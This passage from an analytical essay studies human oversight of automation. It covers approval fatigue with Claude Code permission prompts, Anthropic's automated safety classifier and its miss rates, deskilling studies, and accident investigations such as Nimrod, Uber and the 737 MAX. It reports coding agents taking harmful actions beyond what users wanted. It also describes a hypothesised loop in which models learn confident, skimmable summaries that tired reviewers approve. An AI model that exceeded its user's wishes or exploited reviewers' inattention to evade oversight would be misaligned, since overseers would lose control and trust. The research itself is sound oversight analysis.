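To tell active monitoring from waning scrutiny, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained harmful actions and whether the user stopped those actions before they took effect. It would also have to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty. As users switch to automatic approval, the share of harmful actions they stop should hold steady or rise if they are becoming active monitors, and fall if their scrutiny is waning.

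Even a user who is watching closely can be too late to stop an agent's action. The user can interrupt a long rewrite of a program, but not a command that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API, the interface for other companies' software, are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would average eight irreversible ones.

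People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. On the same interface, Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What an approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it took this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. The two figures may come from different samples, so they don't establish a trend.

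A high approval rate could result from a good agent or from approval fatigue, which is approving requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 dangerous commands and 20 others that the user doesn't want. A careful reviewer who refuses those 30 approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will probably let all 10 dangerous commands through. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

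Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. But a plan is easier to read than a command and takes little effort to change, and a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure a difference in attention, although people may well give more thought to one large decision than to dozens of small ones.

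Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The language rules are almost as broad, since a Python program can do nearly anything a command can. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

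Allow-rules also accumulate. Each one stays in force until the user deletes it, so the number of prompts can shrink over months even if nobody becomes less careful. Sessions without checks limit how much protection a safety case can claim from human approval. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions have no checks, approval can stop at most 75% of those actions, however alert the reviewers are.

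### Making the automated check the default

Anthropic decided to stop relying on prompts that users were approving or avoiding. On August 14, 2026, it made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

The check allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project. A classifier evaluates all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't get an action approved. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step re-evaluates them.

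In early tests, the two steps together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

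The engineers wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. They intended the check mainly for people who would otherwise switch the prompts off. Once it is the default, it also applies to careful reviewers who never change the settings. Anthropic's case for the new default therefore depends on its evidence that few people review carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Based on a model's grading of the harm in each session, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose between manual approval and the automated check, and those doing riskier jobs may have preferred manual approval.

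The check itself needs upkeep. Apollo Research tested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The check also sets aside users' broadest allow-rules, but Anthropic's engineers expect their list of such rules to stay incomplete. They plan to keep adding to the 52 test cases. A change to the classifier's rules requires a new test, just as a new version does.

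Claude Code still relies on the user as a last resort, returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the user then has to take over when things are already going badly.

### Adjusting scrutiny to the stakes

Users don't check all of an AI's work equally, and doing so would waste time. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how closely they check its work. They said they checked more when a task mattered and less when they were in a hurry, had little interest in the task or had seen the AI succeed. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Some deliberately checked less, while others realized they were doing so only when something went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

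This approach works only if people can tell which outputs need a closer look. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers, who completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent made a mistake that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 79% of the rest they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more checking than just running the supplied tests, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to review its own work, so a count of checks would have made the oversight look more thorough than it was. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the mistake, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

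An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after one with an obvious failure, the programmers fixed the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one success can undo the effect of an obvious failure. The experiment did not vary the stakes or the time available, so the evidence on those comes only from the interviews.

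### Repeated alerts in clinics

Clinicians have dealt with automated warnings for far longer than programmers have. Sebin and Karaman Sebin write, citing earlier research, that clinicians respond less as warnings repeat, but two of the papers they cite support narrower claims.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. A 20% acceptance rate would therefore correspond to 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point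 increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

These results mainly compare clinicians with one another, so they don't show that anyone's response declined over time. Ancker and colleagues tested for such a decline with six newly launched reminders and found none. But they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

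The distinction affects the remedy. A hospital can change how an alert looks if people have got used to it, but if they receive too many useless alerts, it should remove the repeats, as Ancker and colleagues recommend. A low acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since clinicians are often right to dismiss a warning.

The other paper concerns software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital and measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

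| Examinations | First three of the day | Later in the day |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors respond less to the prompts as the day goes on, but they did not measure responses to individual prompts. Ordinary tiredness is a less likely explanation, because it should also have lowered detection without AI. AI-assisted detection fell by 11.5 points more than unassisted detection, but this difference is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about −1 to 24 points based on the published figures. Even later in the day, doctors with AI did about as well as those without it.

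*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or deliberately disabled them.

Field studies seldom measure a catch rate, but a study in 16 Kenyan clinics came close. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, so the clinicians kept out at most 42%. A harmful recommendation in the notes does not necessarily harm the patient, though. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the researchers linked to the system.

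### When the machine is off

Even an attentive overseer needs enough skill to judge the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, did all 1,443 colonoscopies.

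The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

Patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male, and their reasons for having the examination differed. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after adjusting for age and sex, but the study had no comparison centres without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists season and trends over time as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

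If the drop is real, the harm depends on how often the software is off. In 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. If these doctors gained that much over their original rate, they would find adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Overall, the centres would find adenomas in more patients than before if they used AI in over 43% of examinations, and a centre that always used it would be better off until the software failed.

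Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
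| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. But the experienced doctors' result is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much.

The Norwegian trial measured skill after the software was no longer in use, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary decline matters for oversight, because a system in daily use can fail without warning, and the people who have been relying on it must then take over.

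Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors did not get worse at detection without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In an earlier study of 66 pilots by Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues, though, those who had practised recently tended to fly better by hand. Neither study followed pilots over several years, so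 we can't tell from them how fast these skills fade.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a code reviewer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, but they chose this approach themselves and may have been keener to learn.

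### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi blame much of this on how developers design agents. They argue that users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Frequent approval requests encourage users to approve quickly, and users who hand over the work lose the practice they need for good judgement.

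Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The system would then become harder to oversee because its overseers had become less careful. They offer no measurements of this loop.

Mitchell and her co-authors' strongest claim, that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it, goes beyond the field data. The Norwegian doctors showed no significant decline, and Ancker's clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas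 an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

Their remedies include asking for fewer and more important approvals, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Researchers have tested some of the others, mostly in short experiments on different tasks:

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Did not help in the heart-sound trial |
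| Plant known errors | Helped students find similar targets, but not a different kind |
| Take breaks | Reduced the decline in experiments with Mackworth's clock task |
| Do the task regularly without AI | Improved monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | New proposal, not yet tested |

Another suggestion is to track how long reviews take. Programmers in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But fixing a mistake takes time, which may explain the longer sessions. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer could, for example, leave the window open without reading.

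They recommend using several remedies together and call for research on whether these work. A company could start by testing one remedy, having half of its reviewers work without AI one day a week and then planting errors in everyone's queue. It would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 50% to 60%, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. The test would also have to run for months, because a remedy that works at first may stop working once people get used to it.

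## Accident investigations and outdated safety assessments

Few companies test their overseers for months, so much of the evidence about oversight over many years comes from accidents. Official investigators can obtain records and question witnesses that outside researchers never reach, and they can compare the assumptions in a safety assessment with what people did. But they start from a disaster and look back for its causes, so their reports are better evidence of how an assumption failed than of how often such assumptions fail.

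### An aircraft presumed safe

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees. The compartment containing the duct had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

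This hazard built up over two decades as engineers fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote a safety case for the aircraft. It cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

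Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer whose inquiry produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fire hazard from the hot duct was among these hazards. The Ministry of Defence's team later rated it "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, said afterwards that the team had graded an explosion there as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

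Thirty years of service was weak evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even a spotless record of that length gives only a 50% chance of another 30 years without a failure. The aircraft and its use also changed over that time. Flights before 1989 could provide little evidence about the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, in Kosovo and later in Afghanistan and Iraq. It also kept them in service longer than planned because their replacement was late.

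Several people could have noticed the problem. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the ministry's team was still working on the safety case, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base knew how the aircraft behaved in practice but had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

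Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of his review, describes how the ministry's logistics branch pursued a 20% cut in costs while the ministry abolished several safety posts and audits. Baber told him that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. The evidence for the faults in the safety case is stronger than the evidence for their cause, because investigators can count the open hazards in the files but cannot test whether the same team would have closed them with a larger budget.

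### A test car with one person watching

Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Its main safety assumption has to be inferred from how the car worked, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

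The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency but held back the brakes for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the human operator take over. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so by design the software did not attempt it.

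Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The design depended on an attentive person in the driver's seat. Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to label unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and increased the remaining operator's work.

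On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

Uber's supervisors could have noticed that operators were not watching the road, because every car had a camera pointed at the driver. They seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It handled each case individually, although the 18 cases together were also evidence against the test programme's basic assumption that operators would watch the road.

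The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of ways to counter automation complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight; and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The evidence for complacency is less direct than the evidence for distraction. The operator was already streaming the show when the trip began, so her attention did not fade gradually during it. If the car's reliability made her careless, it must have done so earlier, perhaps over the 73 times she had completed the route in autonomous mode. But investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any of her earlier recordings, so nobody knows when the habit started or whether she would also have watched television while driving an ordinary car. The camera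 footage does at least avoid the circular argument that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

### A new assessment with an old test

Boeing reassessed the 737 MAX after changing its design, but the reassessment did not reveal the danger. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when an external sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees.

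Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots evaluate the new version in a simulator. It then kept the hazard rating for an unwanted activation at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have brought stricter safety requirements. In setting the rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, correct it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure.

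NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why the simulator tests were poor evidence for this. Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real failure, the same sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the air therefore had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single problem presented in the simulator.

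Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew had corrected all but the last few of these movements. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Its crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required, but the aircraft still tended to dive and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest they switched the motor on again about half a minute before the crash.

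A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but the NTSB found that their response did not match Boeing's assumptions either. The captain corrected several unwanted movements before he switched off the motor, and he switched it on again before turning it off for good. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude alerts to an engineer, so the airline also had a chance to notice the fault.

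Indonesian investigators found that design errors and a lack of information about handling failures had contributed to the Lion Air crash, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman said the crews had reacted differently from what was assumed in certification. The NTSB also criticised the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules. They let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' reactions but did not explain how to account for several alerts at once.

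Unlike Uber's operator, the pilots were paying attention. The assumptions about how they would react may have been wrong from the start, and giving MCAS more authority made the mistake far more dangerous. Boeing reconsidered the rating, as Kelly and McDermid's method would require, but a new assessment helps little if it repeats a test that omits the conditions of a real failure.

### Raising the limit at Hunterston B

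Hunterston B was a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland with two gas-cooled reactors. Each reactor's core was a stack of graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and for the control rods that shut the reactor down. Radiation causes the bricks to crack as they age, and nobody can replace them. A badly cracked core could shift in an earthquake and block the control rods.

The station's owner, EDF, expected cracks, and its safety case set a limit on them. In March 2018, EDF shut down Reactor 3 for a planned inspection and found that cracks were forming faster than it had predicted. It later estimated that there were about 370 cracks, above the limit of 350. The reactor stayed off for more than two years while EDF prepared a revised case to raise the limit to about 700.

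The Office for Nuclear Regulation let Reactor 3 restart in August 2020 for about six months of generation. It mainly considered whether operators could still shut the reactor down in any credible fault, including an earthquake of a severity expected only about once in 10,000 years. EDF's evidence included inspections, computer models, and shaking tests on a quarter-scale model of a core. The reactor also had backup ways to shut down, including jointed control rods that could pass through a distorted channel. The regulator concluded that the core could tolerate more cracks than it was likely to develop before the permission expired.

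On its face, this looks like drift. A company with a financial interest in restarting exceeded a safety limit and then asked to double it. Its predictions had just proved too optimistic, which is a reason to doubt its other models. Some campaigners objected that nobody could be sure how a heavily cracked core would behave in an earthquake.

Still, the way EDF raised the limit is a reason to call the change sound maintenance. The reactor stayed off during the analysis, so EDF lost money until the question was settled. The old limit was a cautious allowance, not the point at which the control rods would jam, so it was reasonable to ask how far away that point was. A regulator with the power to refuse then examined the answer and gave permission only until the reactor had generated a set amount of electricity. On the Nimrod, by contrast, people had tolerated fuel leaks for decades while the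 aircraft kept flying.

EDF shut Reactor 3 for good in November 2021 and the other reactor in January 2022, earlier than it had once planned. Neither had a serious accident, but that doesn't settle whether the new limit was safe, because it is almost no evidence of how the reactors would have behaved in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake. Even if the cracked core had been certain to fail in such an earthquake, it would have had a 99.99% chance of getting through a year without one.

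### Theories of drift

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an influential explanation of why organisations drift towards accidents. He pictured working practice as a point that moves around inside three boundaries, beyond which lie business failure, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push practice away from business failure by cutting costs, and workers push it away from unmanageable workload by saving effort. Both pressures tend to move it towards accidents.

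People at work often can't see how close that third boundary is. In a system with several layers of protection, breaking one layer usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. Each group can therefore weaken its own layer and see no harm. This fits Uber's test programme, where the company saved labour by removing the second person, engineers simplified their work by disabling Volvo's automatic braking, and the cars kept completing their routes. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to counter the drift towards the boundary only while they lasted. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise recovering near it.

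Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied how engineers come to accept warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint. Engineers had found erosion on them as early as the second shuttle flight, and the process she describes went roughly like this:

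1. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict.
2. They analyse it and conclude that the risk is acceptable.
3. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis.
4. The damage becomes part of what they expect, so they judge the next, slightly worse case against it.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The engineers followed NASA's procedures at each step, and only an outsider who compared the last step with the original design would have seen how far they had moved from it. Haddon-Cave applied her phrase to the Nimrod's history of fuel leaks.

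Her account also makes Hunterston B harder to judge, because NASA's engineers had done calculations and obtained approval too. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and the engineers counted this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were never designed to erode at all. Erosion showed that the engineers did not understand something that was happening, so it could not be evidence of a safety margin. EDF was in a better position because it had expected graphite to crack, but it had not expected the cracks to form so quickly. The strength of its case therefore depends on whether, before restarting the reactor, it had understood why its prediction was wrong.

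Sidney Dekker built on both theories in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He argued that complex organisations can fail through many small decisions, each reasonable given what people knew at the time, and that regulators often approve these decisions. In such cases, he argued, looking for a broken component or a guilty person misses the cause. One of his main examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed 88 people after a screw that moved part of the tail wore out. When the aircraft's basic design was new, the manufacturer recommended greasing this screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996, the airline's interval had grown to about 2,550 hours. Five increases of 50% would have about the same effect, and none would look reckless alone.

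The 737 MAX fits these theories less well. Boeing expanded MCAS in steps, but it made the crucial changes within a few years and before any airline had flown the aircraft. MCAS had no long record of success to make people careless about it. A company that looks only for slow drift could miss a single change that invalidates an old test.

### Hindsight

Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was predictable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about a city that had not paid someone to watch for floods. Given the same information about the risk, 24% of participants deciding in advance thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

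Accident investigators are always in the second group. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of low staffing, declining experience and too much work for too few aircraft. Officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* calls the warnings "very prescient". But the passages quoted there describe general strain and do not mention hot ducts or refuelling. They would have seemed just as prescient after an engine failure or a navigation error. The burst duct in 2004 was a better warning because it concerned a particular part that could start a fire.

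Investigators can limit hindsight bias by relying on what people recorded before the accident. Uber's list of 18 phone violations and BAE Systems' list of open hazards both existed before the accidents, and even a reader who knew nothing of the accidents could see that the lists contradicted a claim of safety.

The physical facts can also be uncertain. Most of XV230's wreckage disappeared after the crash, and Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's conclusion about where the fuel had come from. Investigators also write for a particular purpose. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, warns that KNKT's reports "may be misleading" if used for anything other than improving safety. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident has good reason to list every weakness, including some that made no difference to the accident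 under investigation.

### Studying only the failures

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech by Haddon-Cave (2013) to the oil and gas industry, lists 12 parallels between the loss of XV230 and that of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, including a "can do" attitude, budget cuts, outsourcing and the normalisation of deviance. Most of the list would also apply to many organisations that have never had a disaster. The two inquiries were also not independent, since Haddon-Cave had advice from NASA and adopted concepts that had become familiar from NASA's accidents.

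Accident reports don't show how common such features are in organisations that had no accident. Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have a serious accident, and investigators find normalised deviance in nine of the ten. If 60% of the other 990 organisations have it too, the accident rate is about 1.5% among organisations with normalised deviance and 0.25% among those without it. Normalised deviance would then be an important warning sign, although more than 98% of the organisations that showed it would still have no accident. But if 90% of the accident-free organisations have it, the accident rate is 1% in both groups and normalised deviance does not help predict accidents, even though the ten accident reports would be the same.

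NASA's O-ring data show that studying only failures can be misleading. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers discussed whether cold weather damaged the rings. They looked at earlier flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern, because those flights had launched in both warm and cool conditions. The commission later added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far lower than on any of these flights.

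From the 1980s, a group at Berkeley instead studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and other organisations that did dangerous work under pressure for years with few serious accidents. Their findings count against any claim that drift towards disaster is inevitable. However, studying only successful organisations has the same flaw as studying only failures, because some of the practices that seem to keep the successful ones safe may be just as common in organisations that fail.

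### What would count against the theories

Theories of drift can explain almost any outcome, so they don't help an engineer decide whether a particular company is in danger. Under these theories, a company that relaxes its rules and has an accident has drifted into failure. If it has no accident, it has not yet reached the boundary of safe operation. If it tightens its rules, a safety campaign has temporarily pushed it back from that boundary.

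More precise versions of Rasmussen's theory could be refuted. The theory implies that practice usually moves away from the safety assessment under cost pressure, and moves faster where people get no feedback about their safety margin. To test this, researchers could choose a hundred organisations before any of them has an accident, record each year how far their practice differs from what their safety assessments assume, and have people who haven't seen those records count serious incidents. The results would count against the theory if practice moved towards caution as often as away from it, or if the organisations that moved furthest from their assessments had no more serious incidents than the rest.

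Such a study would be slow, and disasters would be too rare to count. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, researchers who followed a hundred organisations for ten years would see one on average. They would have to count milder events instead, such as failed protective systems or missed inspections, and assume that these have the same causes as disasters.

Regulators' files could provide some of the missing comparisons sooner. They include cases where a company exceeded a limit and stopped, and others where it obtained a higher limit and continued. Hunterston B is one such case, but it is well known because it was controversial, so a fair sample would also have to include routine approvals that received no public attention.

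## Reassessment rules for AI and outside reviews of developers' claims

EDF needed a regulator's agreement before it could raise its limit on cracks. An AI company may also need outside agreement, depending on what it sells. A maker of diagnostic software in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making many kinds of change. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot mostly decides for itself whether an old assessment is still valid.

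### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Software that is retrained on new data might therefore need a new application each time. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* in their first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

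FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

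In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more patients. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the plan covers the change. The retrained software might also be able to predict instability 15 minutes before it starts. The manufacturer couldn't advertise this without a new application, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and nobody has assessed that use.

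A manufacturer also goes outside the plan if it doesn't follow the protocol, for example by lowering the pass mark after a failed test. Comparing every version with the original, rather than with the one before, prevents small losses from adding up. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could take the software from 95% to 85% sensitivity without failing a test. Similarly, when a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, US law requires it to use the existing device as it was before any changes under a plan.

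The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. The veterans' hospital model gave more false alarms even though its software stayed the same, and a change control plan would not have required anyone to check.

### High-risk systems in the EU

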